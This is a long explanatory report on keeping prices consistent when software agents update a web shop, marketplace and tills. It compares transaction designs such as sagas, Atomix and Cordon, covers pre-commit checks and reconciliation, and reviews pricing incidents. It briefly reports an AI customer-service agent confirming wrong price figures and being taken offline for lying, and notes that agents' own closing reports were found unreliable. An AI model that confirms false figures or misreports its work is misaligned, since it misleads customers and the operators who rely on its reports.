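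The comparison is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. The published SagaLLM code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it, so they tested a version they had repaired. In most of their own runs, RAC also used a language model to find the compensations, a practice they criticise in SagaLLM. When they supplied the compensations by hand, RAC did equally well on the two breakdown tasks, but they report no such run for the flights.

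RAC would need some changes before it could undo price changes. A flight booking returns a confirmation number that the cancellation tool can use. But a call that sets a price to $240 may return only a success message, so the log would contain the new price and not the old one. The software would have to read and save the old price before every write. RAC also rolls back everything in its log, so if one task covered 2,000 products, a refusal on product 1,500 could make it undo all the earlier price changes. Running each product as a separate task would avoid this. RAC assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects, so it would skip an email announcing the new price.

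### Discarding failed attempts

Sun and colleagues start from the database's four guarantees and restate them for agents:

| Guarantee | Restated for an agent |
|---|---|
| Atomicity | Effects become visible only if all the required actions and checks succeed, and otherwise the system reverses whatever it can |
| Consistency | The agent may take different steps each time, but the committed result must meet the task's conditions and fit the evidence |
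| Isolation | Agents working at the same time must not invalidate one another's work |
| Durability | The result, the evidence for it and the information needed for recovery survive outside the model's current text |

The phrase "whatever it can" concedes a lot, because it allows an atomic transaction to leave an email behind.

One system analyses data in cycles of exploring files, running code and validating the result. Validation includes comparing the probability a small language model assigns to the agent's code with and without the evidence the agent collected. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent has to try again. The system removes the failed attempt from both the workspace and the agent's memory.

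On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5-397B, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same model. The gap was smaller with GLM-5.2, where the system scored 77.4% and Claude Code scored 74.2%. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts stay in the workspace and memory, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%.

Erasing a failed attempt makes sense when it only produced a bad file that nobody else has used, but it could be dangerous with prices. If the agent's request to the tills times out and the system erases the attempt, the agent has no record that a request with the $240 price may still arrive. A shop can keep the failed reasoning out of the model's text, but it needs a permanent record of every request sent.

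### How Atomix decides

Mohammadi and colleagues leave the model with less to decide. Their software, Atomix, sits between the agent and its tools, and a developer describes each tool in advance in about 17 lines of code. The description includes what the tool reads or changes, how to build its idempotency key and which *effect class* it belongs to:

| Effect class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
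|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database record, hotel booking | The call runs immediately | Atomix accepts the result as final | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Local file | Atomix holds the write | Atomix makes the write | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | Atomix holds the call | Atomix makes the call | Atomix discards it |

When Atomix holds a call, it tells the agent that the action is in a queue, so the agent can continue.

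An agent can always make one more call, so Atomix needs a signal that a set of changes is complete. The *orchestrator*, the program that runs the agents, *seals* the transaction after every call has either returned or been cancelled. Atomix aborts the whole transaction if there is any later attempt to add a read or write. Sealing can't detect a step that the agent never planned. If the agent stops without updating the chatbot's table, the orchestrator will seal the other four writes as if they were the whole job, unless the developer adds a check on the content before the commit.

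Atomix also has to keep agents from interfering with one another. It gives every transaction a number, called an *epoch*, that records its place in the order. For each resource, such as the marketplace price of the coffee machine, it keeps another number, the *frontier*. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to 13 only when every transaction numbered below 13 that touches the resource has finished. The commit rule for a transaction T with epoch e(T) is

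frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed.

A transaction with epoch 13 therefore waits for earlier work on the same coffee machine, but not for an agent that is repricing kettles. Before committing, Atomix also checks whether any data the transaction read has since changed. If so, it aborts the transaction and lets the agent retry with the current data.

Atomix also aborts if a tool call fails, a read is outdated or a check fails. It then discards the calls it was holding and compensates the reversible calls that have already run, undoing each step before the steps it depended on. It labels the result of each effect so that the operator can tell a clean reversal from, say, a failed compensation. This would help a shop owner more than a single report that the job had failed.

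Mohammadi and colleagues tested the isolation rules by having four agents work on the same retail orders, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. Without protection, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. Locking each order only during individual calls barely helped, because another agent could change the order while the first was still planning. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs. A lock on the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but agents then had to wait even when working on different orders. Most of these runs used a scripted pause in place of a model's planning. A version with GPT-4o-mini and eight agents had seven conflicts per run without protection and none with Atomix.

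These results depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. Atomix missed 66 conflicts in 200 trials when resources were defined too narrowly. A shop could make that mistake by giving the coffee machine one name in the marketplace tool and another in the discount tool. Atomix would then treat it as two separate products.

### Tests with injected faults

The main recovery test used GPT-4.1 on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each tool call had a fixed chance of a fault, such as a lost reply or a duplicate request. *Clean success* means the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished compensations. Each of these percentages comes from 30 tasks. The last column comes from a separate test with 500 emails or other messages. The software should have stopped all of them because the job behind them had failed.

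| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Wrong messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 33% | 3% | 0 |
| Atomix without frontiers | 30% | 3% | Not tested |
| Check for outdated reads, then retry | 23% | 7% | Not tested |
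| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

*Checkpoint replay* restores a saved state of the agent's work and runs it again from there. With 30% faults, it completed 16 tasks and Atomix completed 17, which is a statistical tie. Checkpoint replay did worse than Atomix in the message test, because replaying a job can send the same email again. The saga did even worse, since it sends each message immediately and cannot take it back. All the methods delivered the 500 messages they were supposed to send. The paper names no language model for the message test.

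The 57% looks more impressive next to the 60% that Atomix scored without any faults, although the 60% comes from only ten tasks. The other methods' low scores call for more caution because Mohammadi and colleagues tested their own versions of them instead of finished products. Removing the frontiers cut Atomix's score from 57% to 3%, which is odd because frontiers coordinate agents that work at the same time, and this test mostly ran one step after another. The versions with and without frontiers probably differ in other ways as well.

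Faults in the main test were also independent from call to call, whereas real outages tend to cluster. When the researchers injected faults in bursts of three, affecting about 12% of calls, Atomix scored 67%, no protection scored 60% and the saga scored 43%. With 30 tasks each, the difference between Atomix and no protection could easily be due to chance.

### Prices that go live before the commit

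A price field is easy to change back, so a developer would naturally class it as reversible. If they do, Atomix sends the new price as soon as the agent calls the tool, and buyers can act on it before the transaction commits. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this because Atomix has to work with outside services that they can't modify.

The weekend discount shows what can happen. Agent A is raising the price from $200 to $240 and has epoch 12. Agent B is preparing the 10% discount for the marketplace and has epoch 13. Under Atomix's published rules, the following sequence is possible:

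| Moment | Event | Marketplace price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B reads the price and plans a discount | $200 |
| 2 | A writes $240 | $240 |
| 3 | B writes $180, based on the old price | $180 |
| 4 | A commits, while B waits | $180 |
| 5 | Atomix finds that B's read is out of date and reverses its write | $240 |
| 6 | B tries again with the current price | $216 |

The final price is correct, and B never committed its mistake. But anyone who bought the machine between moments 3 and 5 paid $180, $36 less than the intended discount price. The developer's compensation also has to restore the $240 that was there just before B's write, because restoring the $200 that B read would erase A's increase.

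A shop could class price writes as irreversible instead, so that Atomix holds them until the commit. In the sequence above, B's $180 would never reach the marketplace. If an agent's run ended halfway, Atomix would discard the queued prices and leave $200 everywhere. But the agent couldn't read the new prices back before the commit, so the shop would have to check them afterwards.

At commit, Atomix still has to send the five writes one at a time. If the marketplace keeps rejecting the third, the first two are already live, and Atomix records a partial commit. Only a prepare or reserve step in the outside systems would remove this problem. Holding the writes until commit protects buyers from an agent that stops or changes its plan, but the shop still needs compensations in case a write is rejected during the commit. The shop would have to write these compensations itself because Atomix has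 none for effects classed as irreversible.

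## Checking a change before and after it takes effect

Reversing a price change takes extra writes and doesn't undo the sales made in the meantime, so it is better to catch a bad change before any system receives it. A *pre-commit check* examines the whole change while every system still holds the old price. Some faults appear only after the writes go out, so the shop needs other checks for those.

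### A full list before the first write

Most agents decide on one write, send it and then decide on the next. With a pre-commit check, the agent has to plan the whole change first:

1. The agent submits a list that names the product, each system and the number it wants to store there.
2. A program compares the list with a *register*, the shop's own table of every place that holds a price, including the currency, units and tax treatment each one uses.
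3. The program tests the list against the shop's invariants.
4. If the list passes every test, the program sends the writes in order. If it fails any test, the program sends nothing and reports which one failed.

The agent must have no way to reach the systems except through the check. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building checks into agents, counts a check as verification only if a separate component reaches the verdict and the controlling software enforces it. An agent with its own password for the marketplace could ignore a refusal and make the change anyway.

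Staff also enter wrong prices, so their changes should go through the same program as the AI's. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), the AI's actions pass through the validation code that the application already uses for its other work, so the same rules apply to both.

### Price rules as formulas

Different systems store the same price as different numbers, so the program starts by converting each one to what a buyer would pay:

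buyer's price = stored number × unit × exchange rate × (1 + tax still to add)

A system that counts in cents has a unit of $0.01. Google's product interface counts in millionths of a dollar, according to *Merchant API . accounts . productInputs*, so $240 goes in as 240,000,000. If buyers are to pay $240 including an 8% sales tax, a system that stores prices before tax should hold $222.22.

The program can then apply five tests. The "gap" is the difference between the old price and the new one, whichever is higher.

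| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Systems on the list = systems in the register for that product |
| Equality | Highest buyer's price − lowest buyer's price ≤ $0.01 |
| Cost | Lowest price before tax > cost before tax |
| Size of change | Gap ÷ old price ≤ a set percentage |
| Exposure | Sum of (gap × stock) over all products ≤ a set amount |

The one-cent tolerance allows for rounding. If the shop deliberately charges different prices in different cities, the register has to group the systems whose prices should match, and the equality test applies within each group.

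Exposure is the money at stake if every item in stock sells at the wrong one of the two prices. Totaling it over a whole run matters because a change can look harmless when each product is checked separately. A $40 price gap on 30 coffee machines is an exposure of $1,200, but 2,000 products like that would bring the total to $2.4 million.

Suppose the shop has 30 coffee machines that cost it $150 each, and it sets its limits at 25% and, for a single product, $2,000. The old price is $200. These are the results for four lists an agent might submit:

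| Test | $240 in all five systems | $24 in all five | $240 in three of the five | $204 in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Equality | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cost | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Size of change | Passes (20%) | Fails (88%) | Passes (20%) | Passes (2%) |
| Exposure | Passes ($1,200) | Fails ($5,280) | Passes ($1,200) | Passes ($120) |

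Three tests would each have caught the misplaced decimal point. The equality test would catch a dollar amount entered in a system that records amounts in cents.

The $204 in the last column is $240 with two digits swapped, and it passes every test. These tests limit the size of a mistake, but they can't distinguish a wrong price from a right one if both are plausible. To catch this error, the program needs to get the price directly from the owner, for instance through a form, rather than from the agent's account of what the owner wanted. *Beyond Approved Actions* likewise points out that no check of this kind is independent if the agent supplies both the change and the standard for judging it.

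The percentage limit also needs a fixed starting point. Three rises of 20% would each pass, but together they would bring the machine's price from $200 to $345.60. If $24 went live, correcting it to $240 would be a rise of 900%, so the limit would block it. Measuring every change against the last price a person approved avoids both problems.

A list can pass all five tests and still have its writes in a bad order. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on long business tasks, fails an agent that lets a required reserve drop too low, even if later transactions restore the balance. The program can apply the same standard to a price change by simulating the writes one at a time and checking after each that no till would charge more than its label shows. A price rise that reaches the tills before the labels would fail at the first step.

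Google applies a cost test in its automated discounts, which lower the prices in a merchant's advertisements. According to Google's *Set up automated discounts*, a merchant can set either a minimum price for each product, which may not be below the product's cost, or a maximum discount of between 5% and 40%, which may not exceed the gross profit margin. Both rules keep the price from falling below cost. For example, a machine that sells for $200 and costs the merchant $150 has a margin of 25%, and a 25% discount lowers its price to $150.

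This test can give the wrong result if the minimum price treats tax incorrectly. Google wants minimum prices to exclude sales tax in the US and Canada and to include tax elsewhere. A European merchant who pays €100 before tax for a product might enter €100 as the minimum. If the product sold at that price with 20% VAT included, the merchant would keep only €83.33 and lose money, even though the sale met the minimum.

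### Cordon's three phases

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe software that applies this sequence to agents' work in general. Atomix leaves room for a check before its commit, but Cordon is built around one. It divides a task into three phases:

- *Prepare.* Cordon intercepts every tool call. It makes changes to files in a private copy, where the agent can read them and nobody else can. It puts outward actions, such as messages and requests to other services, in an *outbox* without sending them.
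- *Validate.* Cordon examines the changed files, the outbox, the agent's permissions and a record of which data went into which action, all as a single unit.
- *Commit.* If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and sends what is in the outbox. Otherwise it discards both and keeps a record of what happened.

Cordon checks the whole task because a series of acceptable steps can still have an unacceptable result. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and post the summary in a chat channel. Each step is routine, but together they can leak the key. Similarly, writes to the web shop, the marketplace and the tills can each be valid, but only the full list of writes shows that none went to the chatbot's table.

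Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a hazard, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 before the commit, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. This perfect score is less surprising because the researchers built the workflows around risks that span a whole task, the kind Cordon checks for. None of the workflows involved a price.

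The closest case to a bulk price change was a clean-up job that would have deleted many files. The command stayed inside a folder where the agent had permission to work, so a permissions check alone could let it through. Cordon counted the files due for deletion and cancelled the job because the number exceeded its limit. A shop could similarly cap the number of prices changed in one run.

There was no sign that Cordon's strict check blocked ordinary work. On part of the customer-service test τ-bench, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it.

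Like Atomix, Cordon has to send its held actions separately and can't take them back once they're sent. It would protect the shop from a bad list, but even a good list might reach only three of the systems.

### Letting a model do the checking

Telling the agent to check its own list would be simpler. Chang and Geng argue against this by appealing to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. This argument is weak because comparing five prices doesn't require such a proof, and experiments are a better guide to whether the agent can check its own list.

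Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, gave a fairly small open-weight model a company's written policy and had it handle customer-service tasks. In one version of the test, the model had to keep to the policy by itself. In the other, a separate program, using rules compiled from the same policy, blocked any call that broke one. These are the shares of data-changing calls that violated the policy:

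| Tasks | Model alone | With the separate program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

The airline figure of 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm each change. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the figure drops to 36.8%, which is still far above the rate with the program. The agent also made only a third as many changes to airline data with the program. This doesn't seem to have made its work worse, because it became more likely to complete the same task several times in a row.

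The experiment compares a program with a model that relies only on its instructions. A model that reviewed a finished list of changes might do better, and a stronger model almost certainly would. But a price check is mostly arithmetic, which the program does in microseconds with the same result every time.

A second model can also check each change before it takes effect. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), this verifier reads the conversation, marks every requirement as met or not met, and allows or blocks the call. Yu and colleagues rebuilt this method and found that the average airline task took 74% longer with it.

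A model is still useful for checks that involve reading, such as finding an old price in the middle of a help page. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines a program that checks the facts held in the tools with a model that estimates whether the conversation supports the action and whether the agent is stopping too early. Across eleven agents, the combination gave fairly consistent gains on telecom tasks and on a test of tool use, but mixed results on airline tasks.

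Using a model to write the rules is risky. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from policy documents, and 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules couldn't work as written. One required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else, but it also blocked the tools that identify customers. Another rule, from a separate set of tasks, looked sound but refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had done its job correctly. The researchers found this problem by replaying old transcripts through the rules. A shop can test a new limit the same way, by running last year's price changes through it before switching it on. If the limit would have refused half of them, it is probably too tight.

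### Human approval

A person can catch mistakes that no formula covers. The owner will notice that $204 isn't the price she asked for, that the agent has picked the wrong coffee machine, or that the price rise falls in a week when the shop has promised a sale. People are worse at noticing what is missing from the list. If the agent leaves out the chatbot's table, the owner sees four correct prices and has no particular reason to think of a fifth.

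Approval also gets slower and probably weaker as the list of changes grows. Cordon's timings imply a wait of about 12 seconds for each approval, so approving 2,000 price changes one by one would take more than six and a half hours, and 12 seconds is not long to compare five systems. The experiment fixed the answers in advance, so it measured the delay but not the quality of judgement. But if five of the 2,000 prices are wrong, the reviewer reads about 400 good ones for every bad one, and her attention would probably lapse. People reportedly had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions even in a single small shop.

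The shop can ask the owner for fewer and better decisions. For a general price rise of 5%, the owner can approve the rule once and then review only the products that fail a test, starting with the largest exposure. *Agent-First Tool API* takes a similar approach, adjusting the risk rating of each call to the circumstances before the call reaches an approval stage. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) goes further and lets an agent work alone on tasks that automatic checks fully cover, while people supervise whatever the checks leave out. That seems right for prices, provided somebody has tested the checks.

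An approval should also be narrow. In Cordon, each approval covers one action on one object, for one destination and a limited time, so approval to charge $240 this morning does not permit a $260 charge tomorrow.

### What can go wrong after approval

The facts can change between the check and the write. The list might pass at 9:00 with the machine's cost at $150, and the supplier might raise the cost to $245 before the owner approves the change at noon. *Beyond Approved Actions* presents EffectMatch, which ties each approval to the state of the data at the time. The agent can use an approval only once, and the approval lapses if the relevant data changes. A conditional write in an outside system gives some of the same protection, but only against changes to the record it names.

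Even a perfect list may reach only some of the systems, because individual writes can fail. If each product needs five writes and each write succeeds 99% of the time, about one product in twenty ends up incomplete.

The rules may also be wrong. *VReAct* points out that a program will pass any error its rule doesn't cover. If somebody has typed the machine's cost as $15, a price of $24 passes the cost test. If the shop joined a second marketplace last month and nobody added it to the register, the coverage test passes a list that leaves out that marketplace.

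For a database the shop controls, EffectMatch narrows these gaps by checking a command's result before it becomes permanent. It runs the command inside an open transaction, collects every change, including any made by the database's own automations, and compares them with the approved changes. It commits only if the two sets match exactly. On 206 public business tasks, it let every correct change through and blocked every incorrect one that the researchers tried.

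A marketplace won't hold a transaction open for inspection, so the comparison has to happen after the write. The price may match or differ, or the program may be unable to determine which. EffectMatch halts any work that depends on the change in the last two cases, and a shop should do the same.

### Reading the price as a buyer would

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a simple program of this kind. When a write ends in a timeout or an unclear error, the program checks whether the intended result is already there and retries only if it isn't. The researchers ran Gemini Flash-Lite on two small office tasks with simulated faults, 25 times in each setting. At the highest fault level, the task of activating a customer account succeeded in 64% of runs without the program and 100% with it. The share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to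 20%.

Checking seems to have helped more than retrying. In a separate test, agents that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, those that checked and retried about 72%, and those that checked but never retried about 80%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The researchers had also told the unprotected agent not to check anything, so the study shows that checking beats not checking, but not that a program checks better than a model.

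The program can catch only the errors that its definition of success covers. If it checks only that an invoice exists, it will accept one with the amount missing. For a price, it should confirm the product, amount, currency and start date. It should also query the systems itself and ignore the agent's closing report, which *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found to be unreliable.

Reading back the field that the agent wrote to isn't enough either, because another record, such as a trade agreement in Microsoft's software, can override it. A better test checks the prices that buyers see. The program opens the product page as an anonymous visitor, puts the machine in a basket, goes as far as the payment step and records both prices. It also looks up the marketplace listing and asks the chatbot for the price, and a member of staff scans a machine at the till.

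### How Google checks merchants' prices

Google runs checks like these on merchants who list products with it. Its crawler compares the price on the product page with the one the merchant uploaded. Google says the crawler reads the page as the web server delivers it, so a price that a script fills in afterwards causes an error. The crawler can therefore report a mismatch even when visitors see the right price, and a shop's own checker could do the same.

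The consequences depend on whether the crawler or one of Google's human reviewers finds the mismatch. If the crawler finds it, a merchant who has fixed the price can request a website check, which may take up to 12 hours. If reviewers find mismatches, the merchant gets a warning with a deadline and risks having its products disapproved. The review that follows takes seven business days, so a fault that lasted an hour could keep products out of the listings for more than a week.

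Google requires the uploaded price to equal the price on the page, but it describes the checkout problem only as a price higher than the one on the page. This matches the shop's rule that no buyer should pay more than the shown price. Common causes of a higher checkout price include fees added late in the purchase and higher VAT rates in some of the countries a merchant sells to.

Google also corrects some mismatches itself. Google's *Allow Merchant Center to update product information automatically* gives an example in which a merchant has uploaded a price of $4 but the product page shows $3, so Google changes the listing to $3. This feature is on by default. Google always treats the merchant's page as correct, which makes sense because the buyer will go there next.

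Google's automatic update doesn't always suit the merchant. If the coffee machine's page shows $240 and the uploaded price is still $200, the update finishes the price rise. If the upload went through but the page still shows $200, the update reverses the rise in the listing. If the page shows the mistaken $24, Google will copy that price into the advertisements and send more buyers to the page.

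Google tells merchants not to depend on automatic updates. They are meant for temporary problems with a small share of products, and Google can make a correction only when its crawler visits the page. Older guidance from Google adds that if too many products look inaccurate, the updates stop and the whole account risks suspension. Merchants would therefore lose the corrections during a large failure, when they need them most.

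### Reconciliation

*Reconciliation* means comparing the records of several systems after a change and repairing the differences. Finding the differences is easy, but the program also needs a rule for which price is right. Google's rule is to use the price on the product page, which works only if that price is correct.

In the original coffee-machine example, using the price in the master record would erase the owner's price rise. A majority vote would be worse. Two systems hold the old price and two hold the new one, so the price in the tills would break the tie, and that price depends on whether the request that timed out had arrived.

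The program should instead compare every system with a saved record of the last approved change. That record contains $240, so the program raises the price to $240 in every system that still holds $200. It has to wait to update the tills until earlier requests with a different price can no longer reach them. If a system holds a price other than $200 or $240, somebody probably changed it on purpose, and a person should check it before the program overwrites it.

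How often to reconcile depends on how fast the product sells:

loss between comparisons ≤ gap × sales per hour × hours between comparisons

If the tills undercharge by $40 a machine and the shop sells two machines an hour, a comparison once every ten-hour day allows a loss of up to $800. A comparison every 15 minutes brings that down to $20. Few shops could check every product that often, so it makes sense to start with the products that changed today and could lose the most money.

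### When to stop sales

A program that finds two different prices for a product can take it off sale until somebody corrects the price. This protects buyers, but it isn't always in the shop's interest. A machine sold at $200 instead of $240 still earns the shop $50 over its cost. Stopping sales to avoid losing $40 would give up that $50 on every buyer who goes elsewhere. At $24, the shop loses $126 on each machine, so its losses grow with every sale made before the product is taken off sale.

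A sensible rule would stop sales immediately if any buyer would pay more than the shown price, or if the charged price is below cost. For a smaller undercharge, it would alert a person and let sales continue.

A program can also raise a false alarm. If it reads Google's copy too soon after a write, it may find the old price and stop the sale unnecessarily. It could wait for a second reading before it acts, unless the price is below cost. It shouldn't treat a failure to read a system as a disagreement, because a broken connection to the marketplace could then take all 2,000 products off sale.

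### Starting with a few products

A *trial release* applies the change to a small group first and continues only if the checks find nothing wrong. For its automated discounts, Google asks merchants to accept 1% of volume, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally more than 50%. In a run of 2,000 products, the first two stages would cover 20 and 100 products. If each product has an exposure of $1,200, the first stage risks $24,000 instead of $2.4 million.

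The first 20 products are enough to reveal a fault that affects everything, such as a marketplace that is down or a system that counts in cents, but they can easily miss scattered failures. At the earlier failure rate of 1% per write, the second stage's 100 products have a 99% chance of including an incomplete one.

A random sample can easily miss a fault confined to one kind of product. If the agent mishandles the currency on the catalogue's ten imported products, for example, a random sample of 20 products has about a 90% chance of including none of them. A better sample is chosen by hand and includes at least one imported product, one sold in packs, one with an unusual tax rate and one already on sale.

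The shop should split the trial by product, not by customer. If 1% of visitors see $240 for the coffee machine and the rest see $200, the trial itself creates the conflicting prices the shop was trying to avoid. Google also tells merchants not to vary the price on a page by location, browser or device. Each stage has to last long enough for caches to expire and delayed writes to arrive. A trial that ends after five minutes could pass while the old price is still on the way to the tills.

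## Pricing incidents, and how buyers and software took advantage

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent leaving a price half-updated. The incidents on record involve ordinary software, clerical mistakes, and AI agents that gave goods away or repeated a wrong price to a customer. The story of an "OpenClaw" agent that deleted Amazon's prices is satire. The lack of documented cases doesn't show that agents rarely leave updates unfinished, because retailers seldom explain what caused a wrong price, and an overcharged buyer can't tell whether an agent, a scheduled job or an employee was responsible.

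### Knight Capital's eighth server

One of the costliest partial updates happened in share trading and involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a change meant for eight servers had reached only seven. The SEC, the American markets regulator, describes how this happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

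The servers ran a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code checked a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. The same flag had previously switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

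Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the missed server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

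A shop could make a similar mistake if it tried to switch eight tills from dollars to cents but missed one. If it then sent all eight a price of 24,000 for a coffee machine, seven would charge $240 and the eighth would charge $24,000. A system that misses an update is especially dangerous if it still accepts new instructions and interprets them the old way.

Comparing the servers with a full list would have revealed the missing code. Installing the code in stages didn't help, presumably because no order carried the flag until the scheme opened. From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

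Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't linked the limit to any program that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool didn't display account limits, so staff had to know them already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. A shop has the same weakness if its software emails a manager about a price below cost but keeps selling the product.

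Investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the regulator's findings.

### Wrong prices across a site

On 21 May 2010, the American discount site 6pm.com sold much of its stock for no more than $49.95 an item. The Register (2010) reported that a mistake in the site's pricing engine had lasted from midnight to about 6 a.m., and that staff had to shut the site while they fixed it. The cap did not apply to products that 6pm.com's sister site Zappos also sold, according to Slice of SciFi's *Internet retailer makes costly mistake* (2010). These were a small minority, and the company's statement described a cap on everything.

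Softpedia's *Online Store Loses $1.6 Million Due to Pricing Glitch* reported that 6pm honoured every purchase. The company lost over $1.6 million, or roughly $270,000 an hour. Even a crude check, such as a 25% limit on price changes, would probably have prevented most of the loss by refusing the new price for anything that normally cost more than $66.60.

RepricerExpress is a program that adjusts sellers' prices on Amazon to keep them competitive. On 12 December 2014, a fault in it cut some prices on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. The error happened between 7 and 8 p.m. (Channel 4 News, *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Restoring the old prices took a few more hours (Insight DIY, 2014).

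A seller's losses depended partly on who shipped the goods. Amazon told Business Insider that it immediately cancelled the vast majority of the orders. But Amazon also stores and ships stock for some sellers, and City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p* reported that hundreds of those orders were still going out. Judith Blackford of the retailer Kiddymania asked Amazon to cancel her orders, but it kept shipping them. She put her loss at about £20,000, according to The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch*.

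RepricerExpress apologised, and some sellers joined to hire a lawyer. EcommerceBytes quoted advice to choose a repricing program that never sends Amazon a price outside the seller's own limits. It also quoted a suggestion that sellers ship orders themselves, which gives them time to check the price before the goods leave.

The Co-op, a British grocer, blamed "a clerical error" when some of its products on the delivery app Deliveroo dropped to pennies or nothing for a few hours. In the BBC's *Co-op gives away free pasta sauce and coffee by mistake*, one customer said he had received more than £80 of goods for £3.29, including delivery. The wrong prices appeared in only one channel, but this wasn't a partial update, because the Co-op never meant to charge prices such as 15p for squash in any channel.

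### Conflicting prices for the same order

In July 2026 Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, raised its prices by a few dollars. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, an email to one customer said, because of a typing error, that a $66 delivery of 48 rolls would become a $69.50 delivery of 24 rolls. The new price was actually for 48 rolls. When the customer questioned the change, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figures and apologised for "unclear messaging".

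The real increase was about 5% per roll, but the customer had now read twice that it was more than 100%. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the company immediately shut down the agent and sent a correction. Neither account mentions a financial loss, and it is unclear whether the agent could look up the subscription price. CXM recommends that an agent check the source system when a customer disputes a price, and pass the customer to a person if it can't. A wrong answer can cost a company money. In 2024, a tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer about fares.

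The retail case that looks most like a partial update happened on Uber Eats in June 2026. The app advertised a "2 for $14" offer on groceries from Coles, an Australian supermarket chain, including some meat that normally cost more than $30 a pack. Customers paid the discounted total at checkout, but after delivery Uber Eats removed the discount from some orders and charged the difference. One shopper said a $169 order became $379. Loesche, in *Customers furious after being charged more than checkout price*, reported that about 550 orders were affected and that Uber Eats agreed to charge the promotional price and refund the rest.

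The discount had reached the checkout but apparently not the system that made the final charge. However, Uber Eats acknowledged an "issue" without explaining it, and customers would have seen much the same thing if the company had decided to withdraw an overly generous offer. The report doesn't mention an AI agent.

Liquorland, a liquor chain owned by Coles, had the opposite mismatch. It advertised cases of beer at $59 but charged $17.50 at its online checkout, according to 3AW's undated radio report *Customers' dreams dashed as Liquorland refuses to honour beer bargain*. Liquorland refused to supply the beer and refunded the buyers. The careful order of writes described earlier can create the same problem by leaving the charged price below the shown price. Once someone discovers the lower price at checkout, many others may try to buy at it.

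The American department store Kohl's charged some customers the correct price twice for online orders placed between 24 July and 19 August, according to FOX 9's *Kohl's addresses double billing issue on recent online orders* (2026). Kohl's blamed an internal processing error and began reversing the duplicate charges, but it didn't say how many customers were affected. A payment system that retries without an idempotency key could cause duplicates like these, but so could many other faults.

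### How buyers find and use an error

The pricing error at Liquorland in August 2026 shows how quickly one discovery can lead to a rush of buyers. The team behind CW Scanner, a price-tracking website, found 24-packs of Jack Daniel's and cola for $27 instead of about $130. They posted the find on Reddit, guessed it was a mistake and urged readers to buy before Liquorland noticed. Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026) reported about 184,000 views by midday. Other users then found similar prices on more drinks and posted screenshots of their orders.

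Coles' website and app were down for several hours that Saturday, 22 August. Deccan Chronicle reported that they crashed, but Pick and Scroll's *Down down*, a news digest, reported that Coles took them offline. According to the digest, Coles cancelled the orders and began refunding buyers. It doesn't name a source for this, so the cancellations and refunds are less certain than the price. The cause of the error and any loss to Coles remain unclear.

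A price tracker easily finds errors of this size because it records prices repeatedly and looks for sudden drops. It would probably miss a coffee machine that is still listed at $200 in one of five systems, since $200 was the normal price the day before. A person comparing prices across channels could spot it.

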